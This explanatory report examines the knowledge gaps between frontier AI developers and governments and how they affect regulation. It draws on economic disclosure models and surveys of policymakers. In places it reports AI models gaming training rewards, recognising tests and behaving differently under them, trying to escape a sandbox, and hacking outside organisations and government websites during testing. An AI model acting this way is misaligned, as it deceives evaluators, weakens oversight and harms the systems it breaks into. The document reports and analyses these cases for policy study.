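# Knowledge gaps between frontier AI developers and government policymakers, and how they affect AI regulation

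## What developers know and governments do not

A handful of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and governments are now writing and enforcing rules for them. The companies usually know more than governments do about what those models can do and what has gone wrong with them. Economists call this gap information asymmetry, and it is common in regulation. Drug companies know more about their drugs than regulators do, and banks know more about their loans. AI poses an extra difficulty because a developer can use its product heavily for months before anyone outside the company has seen it.

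The companies in question are the frontier developers, meaning those that train models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few others. "Government" is a looser word. Legislators pass the laws, and their staff do much of the reading and drafting. Regulators apply the laws. Testing bodies examine the models themselves, and the main ones are these:

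- The US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in the Commerce Department, evaluates models under voluntary agreements with developers, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*. It was CAISI until recently and the US AI Safety Institute before that; "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.
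- The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Cabinet Office, tests frontier models to give governments a scientific understanding of their risks.
- The EU AI Office enforces the European Union's rules for the most advanced models, and since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to request information and model access and to issue fines, as the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* explains.

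### Three gaps

Officials can lack information about a model for different reasons. One is the access gap, in which a developer holds facts that a government has not received. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it was still training, might have "critical" cyber capabilities under its safety framework (the document in which a developer sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks). The company moved Astra into more secure research environments. OpenAI described this publicly a month later, in *Research acceleration* (2026). It may have briefed officials in the meantime, but its account gives no date for a briefing.

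The expertise gap is a government's lack of people who can interpret or check the facts it receives. At a 2018 congressional hearing, Representative Steve King could question Google's chief executive directly, but he asked about offensive language on an iPhone, which another company makes. *Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI*, by the journalist Alan Rusbridger, retells this exchange and several like it. He chose them for comedy, and they concern phones and social media, so they illustrate the gap but don't measure it. Testing bodies can also lack expertise. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that by November 2026 CAISSI had lost staff and had no permanent leader.

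There are also questions that neither developers nor governments can answer. Some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour to suit, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for the scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. If such a model behaves well in a test, neither the company nor the official who reads the test report knows whether it will behave well for customers. OpenAI is working towards AI systems that do AI research and so improve their own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, but it admits that it does "not yet know" how to get all the way there safely.

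These gaps need different remedies. A disclosure rule can close only the access gap. Hiring helps mainly with the expertise gap, though a good hire also knows which documents to ask for. Only research can resolve what neither developers nor governments know. Even if a law required every developer to hand over every test result, an office with nobody able to interpret them would be no better off. And if a model had detected that it was being tested and changed its behaviour, even a well-staffed office would be working from misleading results.

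Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, develops a version of this argument by comparing six ways of overseeing AI. The simplest system is COMPAS, a statistical tool that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Trade secrecy hides its workings, but a reviewer with statistical training could judge them if the company disclosed them. For frontier models that detect evaluation, Rost holds that even full access to the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the training logs would not let a reviewer judge how they work. Rost rated all six cases alone and offers the pattern as a hypothesis. The sample also includes companies' voluntary commitments, which may be weak because the companies designed them that way, regardless of what the models can do. The argument is not a case against disclosure, since the Astra finding was a plain,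 dated fact that an official could have used the same day.

Sometimes neither the developer nor the government knows a fact that the developer's records would reveal, because the developer has not reviewed them. PBS reported that in 2026 Anthropic found three occasions on which its models had hacked outside organisations during testing. Anthropic found them by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, which it did only after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had hacked another company. The earliest incident dated from April, and if a regulator had asked Anthropic about break-ins the following week, the company would probably have answered in good faith that there had been none.

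### What a developer sees first

The facts about a model reach its developer roughly in the order in which the company builds, tests and uses it.

- Training runs come first. The company watches abilities appear, and bad habits with them. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for passing tests, and more capable models get better at gaming the rewards, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*.
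- Then the company has a working model that nobody else can use. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4, a precedent that *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) recalls.
- Failed tests may come out later in the system card, the developer's report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. The card for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 disclosed that the model tried to escape a sandbox, a sealed test environment, in 1.5% of runs in an experiment where the task had no other solution.
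- Incidents take longer, and outsiders hear of only some. OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of problematic actions by frontier models in September 2026, according to Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, and many had not become public. The total needs care. Some of the episodes came from tests in which the companies were trying to provoke misbehaviour, some were failed attempts, and most had caused no known harm in the real world.
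- Finally, the developer sees what the model does when its own staff put it to work.

### Internal deployment

Much of the argument over regulation is about that last item, internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it similarly, as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses nearly the same definition.

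*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) objects to the word "exclusively" in such definitions. The word excludes, most obviously, a publicly available model with special permissions inside the company, such as the right to change the company's own code. The paper's alternative definition covers any model doing privileged work in the lab. It treats "unreleased models" as a separate problem because outsiders find it especially hard to assess what such a model can do, and so how much damage it could cause if someone stole it. A regulator who asks a company only about its unreleased models will hear nothing about a released one that runs internally with fewer safeguards.

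AI systems used inside companies commonly have fewer safeguards, according to Kwon and Casper. Staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and a company may let an internal system read its private code, write experimental code and launch training runs. Once a company releases a model, users complain about it, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors analyze it. None of this happens with internal use, so regulators cannot find out for themselves which systems a company uses internally or what they do. Kwon and Casper describe the problem as circular because oversight needs information that only oversight could force companies to disclose. Recent laws partly cover internal use.

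Companies also have reasons to keep their best models internal. In April 2025, Stix and colleagues argued that researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers, so a company that can automate their work pulls further ahead of its rivals. They forecast that such a company might then release less to keep its lead. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views*, 20 participants clearly addressed whether companies would release models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep these models internal, and a fifth expected public release. One participant thought a company would keep its large model and sell cheaper ones distilled from it (trained to imitate it), partly to stop rivals from copying the original. Twenty people are too few for the proportions to mean much, but by late 2026 the companies themselves were debating the same choice.

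### The size of the lead

OpenAI reported in September that, as of mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, here mostly writing code and running experiments. OpenAI measured the agents' running time and converted it into eight-hour workdays. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates this as 24.8 agent-hours per human workday, with many agents running at once. Before June, the agents' total running time was lower than the hours the humans worked.

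An agent's running time is a poor guide to its output. In the six months before the post, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary and expects the overall pace of research to lag behind them. Even so, Kahn (2026), *Fortune*'s AI editor, reported that the agents were producing more than three days of "research output" per human day. OpenAI had disclosed the number and the method together, but a specialist journalist still mistook running time for output. A legislator's aide with only ten minutes to read the post would probably make the same mistake.

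The figures also change quickly. OpenAI reported in a separate post on how agents are changing work that median use of its coding agent in its research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. An official given a full and accurate briefing in November would have had a badly outdated picture by summer.

We know less about how much better a company's internal models are than about how much the company uses them. The main public evidence of their capabilities is Mills's report in Axios on 24 November 2026. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and, in internal tests, difficult or even impossible to contain or control. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely, and staff were debating whether to keep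 future frontier models for internal use only and whether to train new ones at all.

The existence of a large lead seems well supported, although the sources are anonymous and gave no test score for "far more powerful". There are two dozen of them, and anyone can inspect some of the models' work. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. The companies' quoted replies did not dispute the lead. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back. The claims about control are less well supported, because they rest on testimony that outsiders cannot yet check.

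Developers' lead is probably a matter of months. Chandar and Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, write that company researchers use models "months ahead" of the public frontier. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*, an attempt to estimate what insiders know that others do not, also measures the gap in months, but warns that two months of information could contain far more if progress sped up.

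Officials who rely on academic papers are learning about even older models. *Frontier Lag* (2026) scored the models in published evaluations on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale of general model capability. The median paper was about 10 points behind the frontier at the time, which was rising by about 12.5 points a year, so the gap was roughly ten months. Developers also use new models internally before releasing them, so a typical paper may describe models about a year older than the ones a developer's staff are using.

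### Why the experts work for the companies

Chandar, Frazier and their colleagues at Stanford and the University of Texas have watched friends leave university posts for AI companies. Chandar and Frazier describe a "Silicon Tower" in which knowledge of AI is accumulating, and they fear that society will lose the expertise to govern what the companies build. They chose to stay in academia, so they have a stake in the issue, but it is easy to understand why others leave, since researchers who want to study the newest models have to join the companies that have them.

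The cost of using those models has the same effect. In mid-August the median OpenAI researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, the median comes to at least $150,000 a year per person, on top of salary. CAISSI's whole annual allocation of $10 million would cover that for fewer than seventy people.

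When a professor moves to an AI company, governments lose a possible recruit and someone who could have told them whether a company's claims were accurate without having an employer to protect.

### What governments know better

Governments also know things that developers do not. A developer can measure how well its model explains a step in making a biological weapon, but it has no good way to learn who is trying to make one or where they are stuck. Intelligence agencies exist partly to find that out. CAISI's evaluations are unclassified, but NIST gives it the job of working with the defence and homeland security departments and the intelligence community on test methods and assessments. CAISI also assesses rival countries' systems, including for hidden backdoors. Britain's AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, described having threat experts test models, and said that it could not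 publish all the results because they often contained sensitive material. What governments know about threats is valuable because it is not public, which also makes it hard for outsiders to judge how much it adds.

Governments can also compare models from different companies, while each developer has its own logs and little access to anyone else's. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading systems before and after release, according to the UK government. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI documented 19 actions by models from both companies in August 2026. AISI also found that recent models with freely downloadable weights performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In the United States, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National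 Security Testing* announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. A body with several such agreements may be the only party that sees more than one company's unreleased models.

A government has its own evidence when AI agents attack its websites. Mills reported in September that OpenAI's agents had breached an Australian government website and tried to hack US government sites. The operators of such sites can examine what an intruder did without asking OpenAI.

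But the people who hold this knowledge seldom write the laws. Rusbridger recalls that when Edward Snowden leaked details of mass surveillance in 2013, most lawmakers in Britain and the United States did not really understand it, and the only people who did worked inside the intelligence agencies. An agency today could know a great deal about how a hostile state uses AI while the legislator drafting an AI bill knows none of it.

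## Economic models of regulating a better-informed company

Information about an AI model is useful to a regulator only if it could change what the regulator does. Economists have studied for decades how a decision-maker should deal with someone who knows more, and their theories help explain what developers tell governments and what they withhold. The theories are simple, and most of the numbers below are invented. The theories are useful mainly for showing which assumptions a conclusion depends on, and many of those assumptions do not hold for frontier AI.

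### What a test is worth

Suppose a regulator has to decide whether a company may release a new AI model. The model is dangerous with probability 0.2, and a dangerous model would do 100 units of harm. Blocking the release would lose 15 units of benefits, whether or not the model is dangerous. A regulator who knows nothing more should block the release, because the expected harm from allowing it is 20 units (0.2 × 100), which is more than the 15 units of benefits lost by blocking it.

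If the regulator could find out for certain which models were dangerous, it would block only those, and the expected cost would fall to 3 (0.2 × 15). So the regulator should pay at most 12 units for perfect information.

Real tests are imperfect. Suppose a test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, and the regulator blocks every model that fails. Out of 100 models, 20 are dangerous, and the test catches 16 of them. It also flags 8 of the 80 safe ones. Blocking these 24 models loses 360 units, and the 4 dangerous models the test misses do 400 units of harm. The total loss is 7.6 units per model, about half the loss from blocking everything.

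If detection falls to 30%, 14 of the 86 models that pass are dangerous. Releasing a model that has passed then carries an expected harm of about 16.3, while the loss from blocking it is still 15. The regulator should therefore block every model whatever the test shows, so the test has no value. A regulator who trusted it anyway would lose an average of 16.1 per model, more than a regulator with no test. With these numbers, the test becomes useless once detection drops below about 36%.

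Poor access, inexpert testers or a model that recognises the test can all lower the detection rate. The regulator needs to know that rate to do this calculation, but even the developer may not know it if the model can recognise tests.

A weak test can still help a government whose default is to allow release. If blocking cost 25 instead of 15, an uninformed regulator would allow every release, at an expected cost of 20. Blocking the models that fail the 30% test would reduce that to 17.5. Governments that test models under voluntary agreements are closer to this case, so even a weak test may be worth running if somebody can act on a bad result.

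### When silence gives a company away

A regulator can also wait for the company to volunteer what it knows. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed in 1981 why this might work well (Duke University lecture slides, *Disclosure models*, 2025). Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) describes a game between a salesman and a buyer, and gives a regulated firm and its regulator as another example. The salesman can be vague or leave out any data he likes, but he can't say anything false.

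Economists use the term "unravelling" for a process in which voluntary disclosure spreads until even silence reveals what a company knows. In a simple example, developers' models have risk scores spread evenly from 0 to 10, and each developer can prove its score. If they all stay silent, the regulator assumes the average score, 5, and treats them accordingly. Any developer with a score below 5 would do better to publish it. Once those developers have published, the average among the silent ones is 7.5, so developers with scores between 5 and 7.5 want to publish too. This repeats until only the developer with the highest score is silent, and the regulator can infer its score from its silence.

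Milgrom's proof is quicker. The salesman can always show everything, so he never gives a vaguer report that would leave the buyer with a lower opinion than the whole truth would. Since the buyer's opinions are never too low and are right on average, they can't be too high either.

If this held for frontier AI, governments would hardly need disclosure laws, because they could assume the worst about anything a developer left out. Milgrom pointed out that it might not hold if the buyer can't verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". An official can't verify that statement by rerunning a developer's published tests, because the developer may have run others that she has never heard of.

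Limited attention can also keep a buyer from learning everything the salesman knows. In a version of the model that Milgrom worked out, the buyer can take in only some of the data, so the salesman reports the most favourable items. The buyer isn't fooled, because he assumes that everything missing was no better than the worst item reported, but he doesn't find out what was missing. An aide who has time to read five results from a developer that ran two hundred tests is in much the same position.

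Duke University's slides add that disclosure has to be free and that the audience has to know the company holds the information. Otherwise a silent company may have nothing to report, or may have fairly good news that isn't good enough to justify publishing. Disclosure isn't free for a frontier developer, which has to spend staff time, remove details that would help attackers, and let rivals learn from what it publishes.

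The possibility of ignorance also gives companies a reason not to look. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2018) shows that if knowing less is cheaper, a sender has no reason to collect a fact she would withhold. She then tells the receiver everything she knows, so a regulator could hear all that a developer knows about its model and still learn very little. Anthropic's delay in finding its models' break-ins was probably an oversight, but a company that wanted to avoid reporting such incidents would have had a motive not to search its old test runs. A duty to disclose is therefore much stronger when combined with a duty to test.

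People are also less sceptical of silence than the theory predicts. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. The senders were right, on average, about how receivers would act, and many receivers were too trusting unless they got repeated feedback. Regulators of frontier AI get little such feedback, because major releases are few and facts that companies withhold may never come out.

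Companies with good results also sometimes stay silent. Top business schools are the least likely to publicise their rankings, and the highest-rated restaurants don't disclose their hygiene ratings, according to studies summarised by the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018). Slightly lower-rated restaurants do disclose, to distinguish themselves from worse ones. A government that always treated silence as evidence of a problem would therefore sometimes punish the best companies.

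### An experiment with incomplete disclosure

Unravelling is about whether companies will disclose information. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, tested what people do with information once they have it. They recruited 330 people through Prolific, an online research panel, and gave each 30 decisions, such as whether a skin image showed cancer or whether a hotel review was genuine. Participants could answer for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned 30 coins for each correct answer. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. The experimenters expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time.

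The study had seven groups. For the first six, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, and at each level one group saw no information about the systems while another saw an accuracy score. A third of the bad systems had a high accuracy score but hid poor training data. The seventh group, of 30 people, faced nine bad systems out of ten but saw both accuracy and data quality, which was enough to identify the good one with certainty.

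Participants who saw no information about the AI systems chose bad ones about as often as if they had picked at random, and they learned little over 30 rounds. They used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when bad systems were common. The accuracy score did not measurably change how often people used AI, but it helped them choose better systems. Over ten decisions, it raised earnings by about 36 coins when three systems were bad and by 24 when six were. When nine were bad, the gain was 8 coins, too small to distinguish from chance.

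The design explains much of this fading. One in eight high-scoring systems was bad when the pool had three bad systems, one in three when it had six, and three in four when it had nine. A benchmark score is useful only if few bad systems can get a high one, and that would be as true for an official as for an online volunteer.

Even the fully informed group handed over only 58% of their decisions, although they could always find a system that was right 90% of the time. This cost them about a fifth of their potential earnings. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish for control and lingering distrust as possible reasons.

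None of the participants was acting as a regulator. Regulators decide on behalf of others, have colleagues and more time, and can demand further evidence, so these effects would probably differ in size among them. The experimenters also fixed what each system disclosed, so no company was deciding what to hide. But in their review of earlier research, Erlei and colleagues report that when nutrition labelling was voluntary, makers of healthier foods disclosed and makers of less healthy ones often stayed silent. Mandatory labels made the bad attributes visible and changed what people bought.

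### Claims that nobody can check

Much of what developers tell governments is assertion rather than evidence, such as a company's claim that it expects its next model to be manageable, or that a draft rule is stricter than the danger warrants. Economists call such claims cheap talk, because making them takes no money or effort and nobody can verify them. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that cheap talk between parties with different interests can still carry information, but only in broad categories.

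A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare works through the standard case, in which an adviser wants a higher number than the decision-maker does. The example here reverses that, because a developer usually wants a lower number. Suppose a model's true risk is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The regulator wants strictness to equal the risk. The developer knows the risk and wants strictness to be 0.1 below it. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the actual strictness and the strictness it wants.

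The regulator can't rely on the developer to report the exact risk honestly, because if it believed whatever number it heard, the developer would always subtract 0.1. But the developer can credibly report whether the risk is below or above 0.7. The regulator sets strictness at 0.35, the middle of the range, after hearing "below 0.7", and at 0.85 after hearing "above 0.7". A developer whose model has a risk of exactly 0.7 would like strictness of 0.6, which is 0.25 away from both, so it is indifferent. If the risk is lower, it prefers 0.35, and if the risk is higher, it prefers 0.85 because 0.35 would be too lax even for the developer.

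With two categories, the cut-off is one half plus twice the difference in preferences, which economists call the bias. At a bias of 0.05, three categories are possible, with cut-offs at about 0.53 and 0.87. At a bias of 0.25, the two-category cut-off reaches 1, so "below" covers everything and the developer can't credibly convey anything.

Two categories with a cut-off at 0.7 reduce the regulator's expected squared error by 63% compared with hearing nothing. A report of "above 0.7" narrows the risk down to a range of 0.3, while "below 0.7" leaves a range of 0.7, so a biased developer's warning is more precise than its reassurance. It seems roughly true of real companies too that officials learn more when a developer admits to a danger than when it plays one down.

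This result assumes that the developer knows the risk, that the regulator knows the size of the developer's bias, and that both want stricter rules when the risk is higher. A developer that wanted no regulation at any level of risk could not say anything credible. The model also assumes that the two sides talk only once, about a single number. In practice, companies return to the same officials year after year, and a false statement may bring legal trouble or damage their reputation, so what they say isn't entirely cheap talk. Even when all the assumptions hold, another outcome is possible, in which the regulator ignores everything it hears and the developer has no reason to say anything useful.

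A regulator with its own experts won't necessarily get more honest advice from a company. In *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, Moreno de Barreda (2010) modeled an expert advising a decision-maker who has an independent but imperfect signal about the truth, and found that this signal might make the expert's messages less informative. The decision-maker still has the signal, so it need not end up worse off. But hiring technical staff may add less to a regulator's knowledge than the staff themselves know, because the company's advice may become less informative.

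### Warnings that rivals also hear

Developers sometimes publish bad news about their models, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it warned that its unreleased Mythos model could find serious software vulnerabilities. Such a warning helps defenders, but competitors also learn from it that the company has built something powerful. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that has verifiable evidence of a danger and must decide whether to publish it, knowing that a rival may respond by speeding up its research.

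Ding's model uses these quantities:

- **q** is the probability that a lab with such evidence is "advanced", meaning that it has reached a technical milestone and a rival could still catch up.
- **u** is how confident the rival must be that the lab is advanced before accelerating is worthwhile. It equals (c + h − v_L) / (v_H − v_L), where v_H is the rival's gain from accelerating against an advanced lab, v_L is its gain against any other lab, c is the ordinary cost of accelerating and h is the added risk cost once the danger is confirmed.
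- **b** is what the lab gains by warning. It includes the protection that defenders provide and any outside reward for reporting.
- **K_H** and **K_L** are what an advanced lab and any other lab lose if the rival accelerates. K_H is larger, because an advanced lab has a lead to lose.
- **k** is the cost of preparing the report, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum, **C**.
- **x** is the probability that the rival accelerates after a warning.

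An advanced lab publishes if k is less than b − K_H·x, which happens with probability (b − K_H·x) / C. For other labs, K_L replaces K_H.

With q = 0.6, u = 0.5, K_L = 1, K_H = 2, C = 10 and b = 2, both kinds of lab would report 20% of their dangerous findings if the rival never accelerated. Advanced labs would then issue 60% of warnings, above the rival's threshold of 50%, so the rival would want to accelerate. If it always accelerated, advanced labs would stop reporting. Warnings would then come only from other labs, and the rival would have no reason to accelerate. In the only stable outcome, the rival accelerates after half of all warnings, advanced labs report 10% of their dangerous findings and other labs report 15%. Exactly half of the warnings then come from advanced labs, so the rival is indifferent between accelerating and not.

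In general, x equals b / b†, capped at 1, where b† = K_H + (1 − q)·u·(K_H − K_L) / (q − u). This holds when q > u; otherwise the rival never accelerates. With the numbers above, b† is 4.

Suppose a government wants more warnings and raises the reward so that b rises from 2 to 3. The last column adds a confidential channel.

| | b = 2, public only | b = 3, public only | b = 3, with confidential channel |
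|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced labs' findings reported | 10% | 15% | 25% |
| Other labs' findings reported | 15% | 22.5% | 27.5% |
| Chance the rival accelerates after a public warning | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| Accelerations per 100 dangerous findings | 6 | 13.5 | 5.5 |

The higher reward brings in 50% more warnings, but it more than doubles the number of times the rival accelerates. An official might easily miss the second effect, because the reward has worked by any ordinary measure. There are more warnings, all of them are true, and half still come from advanced labs.

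Whether it has made anyone safer depends on the relative size of the two effects. If defenders take 3 percentage points off the chance of an accident and an accelerating rival adds 5, a warning helps as long as the rival accelerates less than 60% of the time. The rival stays below that rate with a reward of 2 but not with a reward of 3. Ding proves that the problem can't arise without outside rewards, because the lab is itself exposed to the accident and wouldn't bear the costs of a warning that made one more likely. That guarantee weakens if the rival's haste endangers people whose losses the lab doesn't share.

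The confidential channel lets a lab warn defenders without its rival finding out. A confidential report reaches fewer defenders, so in the table it is worth 2.5 to the lab, compared with 3 for a public warning. An advanced lab that reports confidentially therefore gives up 0.5 but avoids an expected loss of 2x, where x is the chance that the rival accelerates after a public warning. If x were above 0.25, every advanced lab would report confidentially, only the other labs would issue public warnings, and the rival would stop reacting to them. So x settles at 0.25. With the channel, labs report more dangers and the rival accelerates less often. In Ding's own numerical example, adding a confidential channel cuts the chance of acceleration after a public warning from 61% to 8% and makes the fall in accident risk more than six times as large.

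That is a good argument for letting developers report to a government body in confidence, but it depends on a channel that never leaks. It also assumes that there is only one rival, that the warning reveals nothing directly about the model's abilities, and that the rival can still close the lead. If the lead were too large to close, news of progress would discourage the rival and the effect would reverse. There is little direct evidence, and Ding notes that public records can't show whether Anthropic's warning changed OpenAI's release schedule. The best example of a lab reacting to news of progress comes from mathematics, where OpenAI reported that it began targeted work on the Navier–Stokes problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

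### Making unsafe developers opt out

The approaches so far depend on what a company chooses to reveal. A regulator could instead design rules under which a company with an unsafe model would rather stay out of the market, so that the regulator never has to learn what the company knows. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) works out when this is possible.

In their scheme, a provider pays an entry fee and picks a licence from a menu. Each licence limits how much the provider may charge, depending on how its system performs in testing. Suppose the fee is 60 and a licence is worth 100 if the system passes a test and nothing if it fails. A provider whose system passes 90% of the time expects 90 and enters, while one whose system passes half the time expects 50 and stays out. The regulator doesn't need to know in advance which systems are likely to pass, because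 providers use their own knowledge of their systems to decide whether to enter.

Singh and colleagues prove that a menu can keep out every non-compliant provider and keep in every compliant one only if the non-compliant results form a credal set. Such a set is closed (it includes its own boundary) and convex (any random mixture of two failing systems also fails).

Many sensible rules break the second condition. Suppose a system must be right more than 70% of the time for each of two groups of users. One system scores 90% for the first group and 60% for the second, and another has the reverse scores, so both fail. But a provider that sends each query to one of the two at random scores 75% for both groups and passes. No menu of licences can exclude the two systems and admit the mixture, because the mixture's expected earnings from any licence are the average of the two systems' expected earnings.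 If neither system can recover the fee, the mixture can't either. The regulator could refuse the mixture, but then it would also have to refuse a single system that scores 75% for both groups.

This is awkward for AI regulation, which relies heavily on checklists. A provider is non-compliant if it fails any one item, and the union of several failing sets usually isn't convex. A regulator could instead set the threshold on a weighted average across groups, which satisfies the condition but lets good results for one group make up for poor results for another.

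The scheme worked in a small trial with image classifiers. Singh and colleagues used a dataset in which most waterbirds appear against water, so a carelessly trained model learns to recognise the background instead of the bird. With a fee of 15, the licence of a model trained to avoid this mistake grew to the maximum of 250, while the carelessly trained model never recouped its fee.

The scheme is harder to apply to frontier models because it assumes that providers act on expected profit and know how their own systems will perform. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that the builders of AI agents can't be sure what those agents are optimising. A developer that wrongly believes its model is safe will pay the fee and enter the market. The scheme would also wrongly license a model that behaves better in tests than in use. And because a licence affects only sales,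 it doesn't deter a company that makes its money by using the model internally.

### When a weak rule lowers safety

Governments also have to decide which companies a rule should cover. A frontier developer usually sells access to its model to other firms, which adapt it for medicine, law or customer service. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how regulating these specialist firms can make the final product less safe, even though they are closest to the harm.

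In their simplest model, the developer first raises the product's safety to some level, at a cost equal to the square of that level. The specialist then adds more, at a cost equal to the square of what it adds. Revenue equals the final level of safety. If the two split the revenue evenly and there is no rule, each contributes 0.25 and the product's final safety level is 0.5.

If a rule now requires the specialist to reach at least 0.49, the developer can invest nothing, because the specialist must make up the whole difference and still just about breaks even. The developer's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, and safety falls slightly, to 0.49. A weaker rule can reduce safety more. With a floor of 0.38, the developer still gains by investing nothing, and safety drops by almost a quarter. A floor below 0.375 has no effect, and one above 0.5 can no longer reduce safety.

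Rules that bind both companies can avoid this. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, which is more than it earned without regulation. Both wanted to invest more from the start, but neither could trust the other to follow through. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

However, the backfiring effect doesn't appear in the more detailed model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), which includes several competing specialist firms. In this model, minimum standards raise investment in safety whether they apply to the developer or to the specialists. Tsoy also finds that the developer may invest too little without regulation, since it doesn't receive the full value of a safer model, and that strict rules reduce profits and might drive the developer out of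 the market. The model covers everyday errors such as bad advice and excludes catastrophic risks.

Laufer and colleagues assume that everyone can see how safe the product is and that the regulator enforces its rule perfectly, so hidden information doesn't cause the harm in their example. But with an even split, a floor on the specialist backfires when set between 0.375 and 0.5, and to avoid that range a regulator would have to know how safe the product would have been without the rule. The companies are much better placed than the regulator to know this.

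## Surveys and experiments with policymakers

The economic models assume that a regulator knows less than the company, but they can't be used to measure how much less. Researchers have mostly studied this gap by surveying policymakers. Surveys can measure attitudes (such as whether a legislator wants AI regulated), self-rated knowledge (how well informed she feels) or tested knowledge (how well she answers factual questions). Nearly all the published figures are about attitudes or self-rated knowledge, and none of the surveys below tested what policymakers know about frontier models.

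The surveys cover very different people:

- Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed random samples of elected officials in US counties, municipalities and townships. They reached 524 in spring 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and 504 a year later.
- Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, emailed 7,355 US state legislators in December 2021. They heard back from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%.
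- Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) gives the results of a YouGov poll of 108 British MPs in May 2023. Appraise is a network for people who work in AI policy and advocacy.
- The National Assembly of Zambia sent a questionnaire to all its members and staff before designing a training course, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Building AI literacy in parliaments* (2026).
- Penta Group, a firm that advises companies on dealing with Washington, surveyed 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff between 3 February and 20 April 2026. Penta Group's *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026) adds that the sample included "key opinion formers", so some respondents may not have worked in government.
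- Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 US national security practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% worked in the US government or had done so, for a median of ten years.

### What policymakers want

Support for regulation is broad and grew quickly after ChatGPT's release. Among local US officials, the share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023. Support rose most among Republicans, from 43% to 68%. In Penta's 2026 survey, 51% of respondents put AI among the three areas most in need of more federal regulation, compared with 34% for cryptocurrencies.

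Of the local officials, 72% favoured regulation to ensure that deployed AI systems are safe, robust and fair, and 96% of the state legislators supported the careful management of AI. Few people would probably object to either, and an official can hold these views without knowing much about AI. Support was lower when the question named a particular rule. Only 45% of the state legislators would support a law requiring companies to carry out risk assessments for certain AI products, and that was the second most popular proposal, after data privacy.

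Jacobson and colleagues also asked legislators to choose between the view that it is too soon to regulate AI because "we don't know enough about it yet" and the view that the risks of waiting are too large. Sixty-five percent chose to start now, with no significant difference between the parties.

The parties differed over how to fix the lack of knowledge. Republican legislators were about 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support building government capacity and expertise in AI. The sample had only about 40 Democrats and 80 Republicans, but a 31-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Republicans also ranked private companies much higher among the groups policymakers should listen to. Both parties, however, ranked academics second of seven groups, on average, as advisers on AI's ethical and social effects.

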